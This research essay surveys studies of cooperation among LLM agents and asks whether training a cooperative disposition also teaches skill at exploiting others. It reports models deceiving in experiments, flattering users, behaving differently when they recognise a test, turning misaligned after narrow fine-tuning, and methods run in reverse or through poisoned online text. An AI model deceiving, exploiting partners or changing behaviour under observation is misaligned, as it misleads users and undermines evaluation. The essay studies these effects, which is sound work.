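*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a few words in a prompt can change how cooperative a model's strategies are. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three repeated games and then turn them into computer code. The prompt described the desired attitude as either collective, with words such as "altruistic", or selfish. In a public-goods game, where players choose whether to pay into a fund that benefits everyone, Claude's strategies cooperated 68 per cent of the time under the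 collective wording and 8 per cent under the selfish wording, compared with 67 and 9 per cent for GPT's and 39 and 14 per cent for Gemini's.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever combination of model and attitude was earning more. The table gives the share of users who ended up with collective strategies, and total welfare on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 100 (the best).

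| Game | Groups of 4: collective share | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: collective share | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65 | 11% | 4 |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57 | 9% | 23 |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91 | 19% | 15 |

Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups, while Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six and enlarged the overall population. In both simulations, cooperation did better when some groups contained only cooperators, which is much less likely in random groups of 64.

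In the public-goods game, a player who cooperates also loses more in larger groups. The game doubles each unit a player contributes and divides the result equally among everyone. In a group of 4, the player gets back 0.5 and loses 0.5. In a group of 64, the player gets back about 0.03 and loses 0.97, while the others together gain 1.97. An agent needs a weight *a* above one third to contribute in the small group and above 0.49 in the large one, so an agent with *a* = 0.4 would cooperate in the group of 4 and defect in the group of 64, even though its preferences are the same.

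A good disposition also wasn't enough to produce a good result. In the collective-risk game that Willis and colleagues used, the group needs only half its members to contribute, and further contributions are wasted. GPT's collective strategies contributed 91 per cent of the time, but for all three models, groups did best when only about half of their strategies were collective. The models wrote strategies that had the requested attitude but lacked the skill to work out when contributing was unnecessary.

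### Do better reasoners cooperate less?

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before they answer. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two 2025 studies, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, found that such models cooperate less and tend to free-ride, benefiting from what others contribute without contributing themselves. These findings are the most direct challenge to the idea that cooperation and strategic skill are separate.

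Training models to reason better could make them less cooperative in at least two ways. Earlier models may have cooperated because they hadn't noticed that defecting had a higher payoff, and better reasoning only corrected that mistake. Or training that rewards a model for reaching the right answer may also make it more inclined to maximise whatever score it is given. Only in the second case would training have changed the model's disposition, which developers could try to restore without weakening its reasoning.

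Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public-goods game. In one-round games, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning) and the non-reasoning model Qwen3-30B defected almost every time. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated more often, about half the time in most of the games and 20 per cent of the time in the public-goods game.

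Gemini defected with or without reasoning, which weakens the claim that reasoning itself causes defection. But if both versions defect nearly every time, the experiment can't show whether reasoning would make a more cooperative model defect more. Tewolde and colleagues also speculate that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text produced by reasoning models, so switching reasoning off may not remove its influence.

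More importantly, Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points. A model that defects may be well disposed towards others and only following this instruction. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether models can pursue a selfish goal than of whether they are selfish. The instructions may also largely explain the contrast with the steady payments in the collective-risk game, since Claude and Gemini changed so much at zero risk once they were given a selfish goal.

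GPT-4o's cooperation seems to reflect confusion more than kindness. It sometimes recognised that one move was always better but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable". In the Stag Hunt, where two selfish players can safely cooperate if each expects the other to, it regularly failed to reach the better outcome. Tewolde and colleagues also let the models play repeatedly, sign contracts about payments, or hand their decisions to a mediator with a published plan. GPT-4o earned less than any other model under each of these arrangements, although it had been the most cooperative without them.

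The newer models often cooperated when doing so raised their own payoffs. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, average payoffs rose from 0.07 in the single-round games to 0.59 with repetition, 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts. When the researchers simulated users switching to more successful models, the figures for repetition, mediators and contracts all rose to 0.99 or more, while the single-round figure fell to 0.02. The models' written reasoning most often referred to their own payoff and to what the other players would do in equilibrium. Greater strategic skill therefore makes models with selfish instructions choose whichever action gives them the higher payoff, so it doesn't always reduce cooperation.

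Even these models were poor at some kinds of cooperation. When they changed partners every round and could see each new partner's record, their average payoff was only 0.32. Adding information about the partner's earlier partners reduced it to 0.23. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record, which would quickly undermine any system that relied on reputations.

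### Ability and attitude in decision theory

Decision theory offers an unusually clear way to separate what an agent can work out from what it is inclined to do. Suppose an agent plays a single Prisoner's Dilemma against a near-copy of itself and believes that the copy will choose the same move with probability *r*. Evidential decision theory treats the agent's own move as evidence of what the copy will do and recommends the move with the higher expected payoff. On the original payoffs, that is 1.5*r* − 0.5 for cooperating and 1.5 − 1.5*r* for defecting, so the agent should cooperate if *r* is above two thirds. Causal decision theory considers only what the agent's move causes. Since the move can't affect the copy, the theory recommends defecting, which earns the agent half a point more whatever the copy does.

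At *r* = 0.9, anyone competent can work out that the evidential values are 0.85 and 0.15. Whether to act on them is a matter of attitude, and experts disagree about it. Two equally able agents could therefore differ in whether they cooperate with their copies.

The Cooperative AI Foundation recommends observing how a tendency changes as models become more capable, and cites *A Dataset of Questions on Decision-Theoretic Reasoning in Newcomb-like Problems* (Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) as an example. In Newcomb-like problems, the agent's choice is closely linked to somebody else's choice or prediction, as with the copy. A link between ability and attitude across existing models would be a warning for premise 2, because developers who improved one might unintentionally change the other. Such a link wouldn't show that the two have to change together, since models that differ in ability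 also differ in their training text and in many other ways.

Evidential reasoning can't explain the payments in the collective-risk game, even though the models were playing with copies of themselves. An agent that expected all six players to act as it did would compare everyone paying with nobody paying. It would pay only when the risk was above 50 per cent, so it wouldn't pay when there was no risk.

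### Concern, habit or incompetence

The five models in the collective-risk game probably cooperated for different reasons. Much of Grok's generosity was most likely incompetence, since it often misjudged which plan earned more and kept paying into a full pool. The prompt's wording also mattered, as one rewording that kept all the rules reduced Grok's average payment from 35.1 to 20.6. When Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average payment rose from 18.4 to 34.7. Its groups then always reached the target but earned less than before, when they had always missed it.

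Claude and Gemini seem to act more out of habit. They answered the questions correctly and mostly stopped contributing once the pool was full, so they could follow the game, but they contributed even at zero risk until they were given a goal. Gemini kept to the equal split even without the hints, presumably because it could divide 120 by six players and ten rounds. Huynh and colleagues suggest that an equal split may stand out as the obvious answer, or that developers' later training may encourage models to contribute their share unless told otherwise. They present both as hypotheses because their data include only the models' choices.

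Luna is the best candidate for a real disposition separate from skill. With no stated goal, it paid nothing at zero risk and an equal share at every positive risk, which is close to what an agent with *a* = 1 should do if it expects the others to pay. With a selfish goal, it paid much less at a 10 per cent risk and an equal share at 90, which is closer to what a selfish agent should do. But a simple rule of paying an equal share whenever there is any risk would also produce the results with no stated goal. At a 10 per cent risk, a risk-neutral agent with *a* = 1 would have paid nothing, whereas Luna paid 20.

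An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by changing the zero-risk game. The first change would add a calculation showing that payments achieve nothing to the prompt in which the model chooses its move. A model that had paid because it couldn't work this out should then stop. If a model that can already do the calculation, such as Claude, also stopped, it had probably been paying out of a habit that a reminder could break.

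Letting the payments help other players would be more informative. Suppose each unit paid gives 0.5 to each of the other five players. An agent with *a* above 0.4 should then pay, because the others gain 2.5 in total for every unit it loses. If the benefit falls to 0.1 each, they gain only 0.5, and the agent should stop unless *a* is above 2. A model that starts and stops in this way, in several games with unfamiliar wording, is responding to other players' welfare, while one that pays the same amount throughout is not, even if that amount is large.

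### When the model knows it is a test

The prompts for the collective-risk game told the models that they were in an experiment. The original prompt described the game as a "group experiment that simulates a collective-risk social dilemma". The neutral version removed the name of the dilemma but still called the game a group experiment. The results therefore show how models play when told they are in an experiment, which may differ from what an agent would do with its owner's money.

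Models' ability to recognise tests could bias the evidence in either direction. If more capable models recognise tests more often and cooperate more when they do, skill and cooperativeness will appear to go together. But a model might also treat a famous dilemma as an exam question and give the textbook answer, which is to defect. More capable models would then look more selfish than they are, which could explain some of the free-riding by reasoning models.

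The instruction about cash payoffs has a similar problem. The same paragraph told the models that there were "no right or wrong answers", which may have removed any pressure to appear cooperative. Claude stopped paying at zero risk, perhaps because it was adopting the goal or perhaps because it had decided that nobody was judging it.

The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that researchers can disguise a test more easily if it measures one property at a time in a task that resembles ordinary work. For example, an agent that manages an office budget could receive a routine request to contribute to a repair fund shared by six tenants. In one version the fund is short of money, and in another the attached accounts show that it is already full. The experimenter could give other copies of the model the same figures, labelled as an experiment on cooperation. If these copies contribute more to the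 fund that needs money than the copies that saw no label, at least some of their generosity is a response to being told about the experiment.

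## What training a disposition also teaches

Prompts have only a temporary effect, so developers who want a lasting disposition usually have to change the network itself. Premise 3 is that the training used to do this teaches the agent little skill. Whether that is true depends on what the model has to get right during training, which differs greatly between methods.

### Choosing the training text

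A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a huge body of text. Developers can influence its inclinations at this stage by removing some texts and adding others. Suppose they replace transcripts of spiteful haggling with equally long ones in which people settle amicably. To predict what either kind of negotiator will say next, the model must track what both sides want and what they have already conceded. The swap therefore changes which behaviour appears most often in the training text, but probably not how much the model learns about negotiators.

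*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this approach by comparing four models whose training text covered AI differently. The model that saw extra text about well-behaved AI was among those that gave substantially fewer misaligned answers (answers that conflict with what developers and users want). It learned this tendency from descriptions, without practising on anyone.

### Training a character

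Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published an open version of a method that AI companies use to give their assistants a character. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas. One persona is "loving", one puts humanity's flourishing first, and one is malicious. They then trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) in two stages:

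1. A larger model answered a set of prompts in character, and the small model answered the same prompts without any instructions. Training moved the small model towards the larger one's answers and away from its own.
2. The small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. The researchers then trained it on these texts.

The method changed the models' preferences considerably. The three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving persona. The trained models also generally stayed in character better than models that were only prompted when a user told them to stop role-playing.

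Very little in this training rewards working out a partner's intentions. In the first stage the model only answers prompts, and in the second its only conversation partner has the same character and nothing to hide. Maiya and colleagues gave three of the personas five standard tests, and the table shows some of the scores in per cent. MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and WinoGrande tests whether it can work out what an ambiguous word refers to.

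| Model and test | Original | Loving | Flourishing | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU | 67.4 | 65.3 | 64.1 | 53.9 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 74.1 | 74.4 | 74.2 | 73.5 |
| Gemma, MMLU | 60.6 | 59.2 | 59.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 54.7 | 47.4 | 47.9 | 35.6 |
| Qwen, WinoGrande | 59.5 | 70.0 | 70.2 | 67.2 |

Maiya and colleagues conclude that only the malicious persona changed ability notably. That fits the MMLU scores, but Qwen's WinoGrande score rose by more than 10 points under both benevolent personas, over five times the standard error, and by nearly 8 points under the malicious one. Kindness therefore can't explain the gain, and something in the shared training process must have caused it. Disposition training can evidently change a test score for reasons unrelated to the disposition.

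Another possible explanation for the malicious persona's low scores is that the model could have answered some questions correctly but gave wrong answers, because the persona's written character includes giving plausible but misleading advice. Scores on a test of exploitation would be ambiguous in the same way.

None of the five tests measures theory of mind, deception or bargaining. Maiya and colleagues call the tests suitable only for an initial investigation. They suggest that ability may have changed so little partly because they used low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

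### Training on cooperative arguments

Examples taken from games with other agents can teach much more. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to cooperate in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma between two teams of five. Team members speak in turn and then vote on whether their team cooperates. Each team scores 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it scores 6 and the other scores −6. Three of the later rounds count three, five and ten times as much.

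Hsing and colleagues used a larger model, Kimi-K2, to generate the examples. They asked it to address earlier speakers' arguments and make a persuasive case for cooperating, then kept only examples that chose cooperation on principle. They placed the trained model, which they call a seed, among four untrained copies of Qwen. One seed raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent, and teams of only seeds cooperated 95.6 per cent of the time.

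Standard tests showed almost no change in ability. On 1,319 mathematics problems, the trained and untrained models' scores differed by one problem. Both solved 83 of 164 programming tasks, although each solved 13 that the other missed. These results alone would suggest that the training changed the model's disposition without teaching it anything.

But the seed had also learned to persuade. With one seed in the team, untrained agents shifted 61 votes towards cooperation and 28 away from it after hearing the seed's arguments. When Hsing and colleagues limited seeds to stating their votes, cooperation fell from 62 to 38 per cent with one seed and from 98 to 50 per cent with four. The drop to 50 per cent is odd because four seeds are a majority in a team of five and could secure cooperation alone. Unless the figure also counts an opposing team without seeds, the limit must have changed how the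 seeds voted. The test therefore doesn't isolate persuasion as cleanly as Hsing and colleagues suggest, though the shifts in untrained agents' votes still suggest that the seed persuaded them.

Hsing and colleagues also ran their method in reverse, with arguments for defecting. A single seed agent of this kind cut cooperation among untrained Llama agents from 62 to 13 per cent, so the agent was still highly persuasive when its goal was reversed.

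The method probably taught more persuasion than it needed to. Cooperating in this game costs a team 3 points and gains the other team 9, whatever the other team does, so an agent should cooperate if it values the other team's points at more than a third of its own. A model might learn that preference from examples of votes alone. Hsing and colleagues chose persuasive examples because they wanted one trained agent to influence many untrained ones, and they didn't compare them with vote-only examples. They also trained a control model on the same scale with general reasoning problems. A team of five such models cooperated 31 per cent of the time, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the seeds' cooperation.

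In a second environment, called Sugarscape, 100 agents have to trade sugar and spice to survive. Hsing and colleagues gave every agent a selfish prompt and compared a population of seeds with one of untrained models. The seeds completed 91.5 per cent of their trades, compared with 21.6 per cent for the untrained models, and had three times as much wealth when they died. Hsing and colleagues describe this as a cooperative disposition that carried over to a new setting. But a selfish agent would also benefit from completing profitable trades and avoiding starvation, so the seeds could have become more willing to trade, better at it, or both.

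### When the reward depends on a partner

In reinforcement learning, an agent has an incentive to model others mainly when its reward depends on how they react. Suppose an agent sells second-hand bicycles, some of which have worn brakes. Half its buyers believe whatever it says, and the other half believe the opposite. Its developers give it 1 point whenever a buyer ends up with a true belief about the brakes. An agent that tells everyone the truth gets 0.5 points per sale on average, while one that can tell the two kinds of buyer apart can get 1 by lying to those who believe the opposite of what it says.

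If the developers reward false beliefs instead, an agent that lies to everyone earns 0.5, and one that can tell the buyers apart still earns 1. Reversing the reward therefore makes an honest agent deceptive without changing its incentive to tell buyers apart.

Changing the environment matters more. If all buyers are trusting, an agent can earn 1 under either reward without learning to tell buyers apart. The developers could also reward the agent for making true statements, whether or not buyers believe them, so that it would have no reason to think about buyers.

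A reward that ignores the listener may be a poor measure of honesty, though, because a seller can mislead with true statements. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared five measures of deception with human ratings. The count of falsehoods correlated with the ratings at 0.61, while "belief misalignment", which is based on what the listener ends up believing, correlated at 0.79. So the reward that best matches what people mean by honesty may also train an agent to predict beliefs. Tennant and colleagues used moral rewards that depended only on moves and stated payoffs, which gave their model little reason to predict beliefs.

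### Editing activations

A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how developers can use persona vectors to change a character trait by editing these numbers while the model runs. They start with a description of the trait, such as vindictiveness, and collect activations from responses that show it and responses that don't. The persona vector *v* is the difference between the two averages. Adding a multiple of it to the model's activations *h* gives

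*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

A positive *α* strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Developers can also use the vector to monitor whether the trait appears.

This editing involves no practice, so it can't teach an agent to bargain through experience, but it can damage existing skills. Maiya and colleagues cite two studies in which general test scores fell as this kind of editing became stronger. One is the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that introduced persona vectors.

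Self-other overlap fine-tuning trains a model to produce more similar activations when it processes text about itself and about someone else. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, 2024) based the idea on research linking empathy in people to overlapping brain responses to their own and others' experiences. They wrote pairs of prompts about stealing an object. In one prompt the model is the thief and has to recommend a room to itself, and in the other it has to recommend a room to a burglar called Bob. Training reduced the average squared difference between the two prompts' activations at one layer of the network.

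In the main test, the model and Bob both want an expensive object, and Bob asks which room it is in. Pointing him to the room with a cheap object counts as deception. In the "Perspectives" test, the model and Bob have seen an object in different places, and the model has to say where Bob thinks it is. MT-Bench rates the quality of conversational answers out of 10.

| Model | Deceptive answers | MT-Bench | Perspectives |
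|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% → 17.3% | 7.26 → 7.30 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% → 9.4% | 8.81 → 8.40 | 100% → 100% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% → 2.7% | 8.96 → 8.50 | 100% → 95.2% |

Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect, so the fine-tuning did more than a simple prompt. Its effect also carried over to two new stories for the larger models, but Mistral still deceived in over 99 per cent of cases in one story and 59 per cent in the other.

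This method seems more likely to weaken a model's ability to model others than to strengthen it, if it affects that ability at all, which makes it appealing to anyone worried about exploitation. Carauleanu and colleagues added the Perspectives test to check that the models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. The test can't confirm that the method doesn't strengthen this ability, because all three models started at 100 per cent and had no room to improve, but the drop to 95.2 per cent suggests a small loss. An agent that confuses its own beliefs with a partner's will also cooperate badly, for example by failing to mention something it wrongly assumes the partner knows.

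The change in the main test may not reflect a general commitment to honesty either. A model that treats Bob as itself will recommend the room with the expensive object, which is the honest answer, even if it doesn't value honesty. It will also give away the object it wants, which makes it easy to exploit. Carauleanu and colleagues measured how often the models deceived, not how well they could deceive if told to, so the training may have left that skill intact. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) argues more generally that the method rests mainly on intuition and works only if researchers correctly identify which activations represent self and other.

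In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) edited the activations of three small models to remove the effect of their safety training. The models then attributed much more of a mind to themselves, other chatbots and animals. Their scores on MMLU and three theory-of-mind tests showed no statistically significant change, which supports the claim that a disposition can change while social skill stays the same.

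The tests weren't precise enough to rule out moderate effects. For one theory-of-mind test, the reported estimate and p-value are compatible with anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 9. For another, the estimated fall of about 4 points narrowly missed statistical significance. Removing a disposition also doesn't show what the training that installed it taught. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models before and after the training that follows pretraining, and found that this training affects how well they reason about false beliefs. But the training has many aims, so the comparison can't show whether the parts that shape dispositions were responsible.

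The next table lists what these experiments measured.

| Experiment | General ability | Theory of mind | Deceiving or persuading | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maiya and colleagues | Five tests | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Hsing and colleagues | Mathematics and coding | Not measured | Persuasion of teammates | Completed trades only |
| Carauleanu and colleagues | MT-Bench | One easy test | Frequency of deception, not skill | Not measured |
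| Kim and colleagues | MMLU and factual questions | Three tests | Not measured | Not measured |

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's dispositions far beyond that task. Betley and colleagues drew attention to this in 2025 by training models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then gave hostile or harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad but uneven, because some questions bring out much worse answers than others.

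This partly supports premise 3. A collection of flawed programs contains almost no information about how to be hostile in a conversation about marriage, so the models must already have been able to behave that way. The training made the behaviour more likely without having to teach it. Zhang and colleagues provide some support for this. They could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be after the narrow training by using its activations from before that training, when it had read only the evaluation questions.

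*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that a model trained only to be helpful became safer after it was fine-tuned on answers that followed written principles, even in categories of harm that those answers left out. If cooperative dispositions spread in the same way, developers might be able to instil them with examples of fair dealing in one simple setting, without training the agent in realistic negotiations. But these tests concerned harmful answers, and they don't show whether an agent that learns to share fish would also bargain fairly over a house.

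A disposition that takes little training to install may also take little training to remove. In the *Alignment Pretraining* experiments, all four models, including those that had started with much lower rates of misalignment, became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. A company that bought a cooperative agent and fine-tuned it to win sales by bluffing might therefore make it less cooperative with everyone, including the company itself.

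The same effect makes it harder to compare disposition training with skill training. Researchers who teach a model to bluff at cards, intending only to add a skill, might also make it less honest elsewhere. An experiment that measures only skill in one group and only disposition in another would miss this.

### Correlation with general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a way to check whether a supposed measure of safety mostly measures general ability. They applied it to 26 chat models in three steps:

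1. They collected each model's scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities.
2. They combined these into a single capability score, using the weighted average along which the models differed most. It captured about 71 per cent of the variation between models.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety test, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

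A result of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means they are reversed. Ren and colleagues scored every safety test so that higher means safer.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful or power-seeking play in text games | −50% |
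| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

More capable models therefore knew more about ethics but tended to flatter users more. A test of cooperation could have the same problem as ETHICS. Asking an agent which of two offers is fairer would probably measure its general ability, whereas observing which offer it makes might not. Ren and colleagues suggest a similar distinction between moral knowledge and propensities, but warn against relying on it without measuring how each correlates with general ability. Their warning also applies to premise 3, which is appealing largely because wanting to do something and being able to do it seem like different things.

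Even a low correlation across the 26 models wouldn't establish premise 3, because it doesn't show what one training run teaches a model. If developers trained one of the models on persuasive arguments for cooperation, that model could become much more cooperative and persuasive, but the correlation would hardly change. A high correlation wouldn't refute the premise either, because the companies that can afford the most computing power may also do the most safety training.

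*Safetywashing* includes a case where comparing models gives a different answer from comparing training methods. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities a model states and what turns out to be true. Across language models it has a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, so it is a poor measure of whether a model's confidence is justified. But Ren and colleagues accept that it may measure this when researchers apply different methods to the same model. They doubt that researchers will stick to comparing methods on the same model, but premise 3 can't be tested any other way.

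The capability score also omits the skills that matter most here, since none of the 12 tests involves bargaining with or persuading anyone. A disposition could be unrelated to mathematics and general knowledge but closely tied to skill at reading people.

### Tame foxes

In a well-known case from animal breeding, a disposition and a social skill seem to have changed together. Researchers in Siberia began breeding foxes for tameness towards people in 1959, but never selected them for reading human gestures. Hare and colleagues reported in 2005 that young foxes from this line still followed human gestures to hidden food about as well as dog puppies did, and better than foxes from a line not bred for tameness.

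Breeding for tameness may have let the foxes use an ability they already had, rather than giving them a new one, because a frightened fox pays less attention to where a person is pointing. In 2020, Lord and colleagues also criticised broader claims about the experiment, because the foxes came from fur farms that had been breeding foxes for decades. That makes it harder to know which of their traits resulted from the selection for tameness.

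Something similar could happen when developers train a model to be considerate. Its scores on tests of reading people might rise because it has started using an ability it already had. This would still matter to someone worried about exploitation, since a later owner could use the newly active ability for other purposes.

### The missing experiment

To test premise 3 directly, researchers would have to train copies of one model in different ways and compare how well each copy exploits others. One group would learn a disposition, perhaps from examples of accepting fair deals. Another would learn a skill, such as predicting the lowest offer a partner will accept, without any encouragement to be fair or unfair. A control group would train on unrelated text. All three groups would use the same training method and amount of data.

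The researchers would then tell each copy to maximise its own payoff and have it negotiate with partners it had never met, including some very trusting ones. They would also test whether it could predict beliefs, detect bluffs and deceive when told to.

A copy trained to be fair may do badly at exploitation because it ignores the selfish instruction. To check this, the researchers could give all the copies the same short course of reinforcement learning on their own payoff and test them again. The figures below, invented to show why this matters, give the extra surplus that each copy takes from a trusting partner.

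| First training | After a selfish instruction | After a short selfish retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 2 | 3 |
| Skill | 5 | 6 |
| Disposition, if it taught little skill | 1 | 3 |
| Disposition, if it taught a lot | 1 | 6 |

The two versions of disposition training look the same after the instruction alone. Only the retraining shows that one of them produced a much more dangerous agent, and it would also show how easily a new owner could remove the disposition.

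Researchers could use the same design to compare the effects of the environment and the goal. They would train some copies in games that show the partner's payoffs and others in games that hide them. In each group, they would reward half the copies for fair deals and half for unfair ones. If the copies that had to work out hidden payoffs became better at exploitation under both rewards, the environment would matter more than the goal.

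The experiment would need to be fairly large. If payoffs in single negotiations have a standard deviation of 10 points, each copy would need about 1,600 negotiations to give the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1-point difference between two copies. Each kind of training would also need several runs, because runs of the same method can turn out very differently, as two of the eight advantage-alignment runs did.

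The Cooperative AI Foundation has asked for research on how training produces cooperative and conflict-prone dispositions, but expects to fund only work that aims at general conclusions about causes. Hsing and colleagues have come closest to a suitable set of models, since they trained a cooperative seed, a defecting seed and a control. They could instruct all three to take as much as possible from a trusting partner. If the cooperative seed took more than the control, its training probably taught it something useful for exploitation.

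## Spillovers beyond the trained model

Even if the missing experiment showed that training a cooperative disposition teaches an agent nothing about exploitation, research on such training could still do harm in other ways. It could speed up AI development by making AI more profitable, show other people how to make agents worse, or produce agents that cooperate with each other at everyone else's expense. Premise 5 is that no such harm is comparable to the harm the research prevents.

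### Preference training and the pace of AI

The closest precedent is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the method. People wrote examples of good answers and compared the model's outputs. The researchers trained a second model to predict these comparisons, then used its predictions as the reward for further training. InstructGPT differs from GPT-3 only in this fine-tuning, but people rated its answers as more appropriate, and it followed explicit instructions more reliably. Users could already get GPT-3 to do many tasks by putting examples in the prompt, so much of the change was in what the model tended to do.

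ChatGPT, which OpenAI also trained with RLHF, reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI to make AI safer, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers need a basic way of getting models to do what people want before they can study harder problems, such as models that mislead their evaluators. He thought the side effects were small because training on good examples worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. His "wild guess" was that his part in RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

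Oliver Habryka replied that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, and that RLHF was responsible for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, and Christiano was willing to accept that estimate. Christiano guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, and he worried even more that the release had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race.

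They disagreed more about how much of this to blame on RLHF. Habryka's estimates imply a share of at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations, which would make RLHF's share close to zero. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he believed had no RLHF and considered commercially unviable. But he was guessing how Microsoft had trained it, and another commenter argued that Microsoft had just trained it badly.

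One critic of Christiano's defence argued that his work achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and sped up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner has benefits as well as harms, and that people have to weigh them against each other. On this view, a safety method can be a commercial success without doing more harm than good.

### Would cooperative agents sell as well?

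RLHF made models more useful to the people paying for them, whereas a cooperative disposition partly benefits the other side. The item-splitting game of Piche and colleagues provides a rough estimate of what an owner would gain by replacing a greedy agent with an advantage-alignment agent, which cooperates conditionally. The owner's score would rise by about 23 points a round if the partner were already an advantage-alignment agent, but would hardly change if the partner were greedy.

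The first buyer therefore gains nothing and later buyers gain a good deal, so sales might start slowly and then accelerate. This creates some tension between premises 4 and 5, since protection from exploiters is also a reason to buy.

Cooperative dispositions are still unlikely to match RLHF's commercial effect. RLHF improved almost every use of a language model, but skill or fairness in bargaining matters only when an agent has somebody to bargain with. If ChatGPT brought advanced AI forward by weeks, a more cooperative negotiator would plausibly bring it forward by much less. But if distrust between agents were the main obstacle to deploying them, removing it could open up a very large market.

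### Running a method in reverse

Many methods for making an agent care about others can also make it care less. Changing a persona vector's sign is enough to reverse it. Maiya and colleagues used one procedure to train both loving and malicious personas, and Hsing and colleagues also trained a model to argue for defection.

The clearest case is in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. Lu and colleagues trained a moral version of GPT-4o on 400 Prisoner's Dilemmas with worked answers, calculated with a moral weight κ of 0.5. They trained a selfish version on another 400 examples with no moral weight. The table shows how often each version cooperated when it moved second.

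| Version | After its partner cooperated | After its partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-4o | 98% | 2% |
| Moral | 89% | 6% |
| Selfish | 0% | 0% |

Training for selfishness changed how GPT-4o treated partners that cooperated first far more than moral training did, because the model already cooperated with nearly all of them. The selfish version exploited every one. Moral training mainly made the model more sensitive to payoffs. In the one game where the pair earned less in total when both cooperated than when only one defected, moral training reduced the model's rate of cooperation with these partners from 90 to 32 per cent.

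Someone who can already fine-tune a model gains little from this recipe. Piche and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on an agent's own payoff made every open model they trained greedy, and instructing a model to be selfish often has the same effect. Such training is less likely to produce spite, but anyone who can write a reward that adds the partner's payoff can also write one that subtracts it. A published recipe mostly saves trial and error, for example by showing that 400 examples can be enough.

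The research could be more helpful to an attacker without fine-tuning access than to one who has it. If researchers found that certain ordinary-looking texts make models spiteful, an attacker could post such texts online and hope that developers train on them. Such findings deserve more caution than a formula with an adjustable weight.

### When a test produces an exploiter

Work on exploitability raises a more direct problem. One thorough way to measure an agent's exploitability is to train another agent to take as much from it as possible, as Piche and colleagues did. If the test finds a weakness, the researchers also end up with an agent that can exploit it.

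A published score is less dangerous than the trained exploiter. Testing 10 agents against 20 bargaining tricks, with 100 negotiations for each combination, would cost $1,000 at 5 cents per negotiation, so a serious swindler could easily repeat the test. Developers probably benefit more from the results than swindlers do, because they can fix a weakness for all their customers at once. Researchers could reduce the risk by publishing overall scores, sending the successful tricks to developers first and keeping the trained exploiters private.

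### Cooperation at other people's expense

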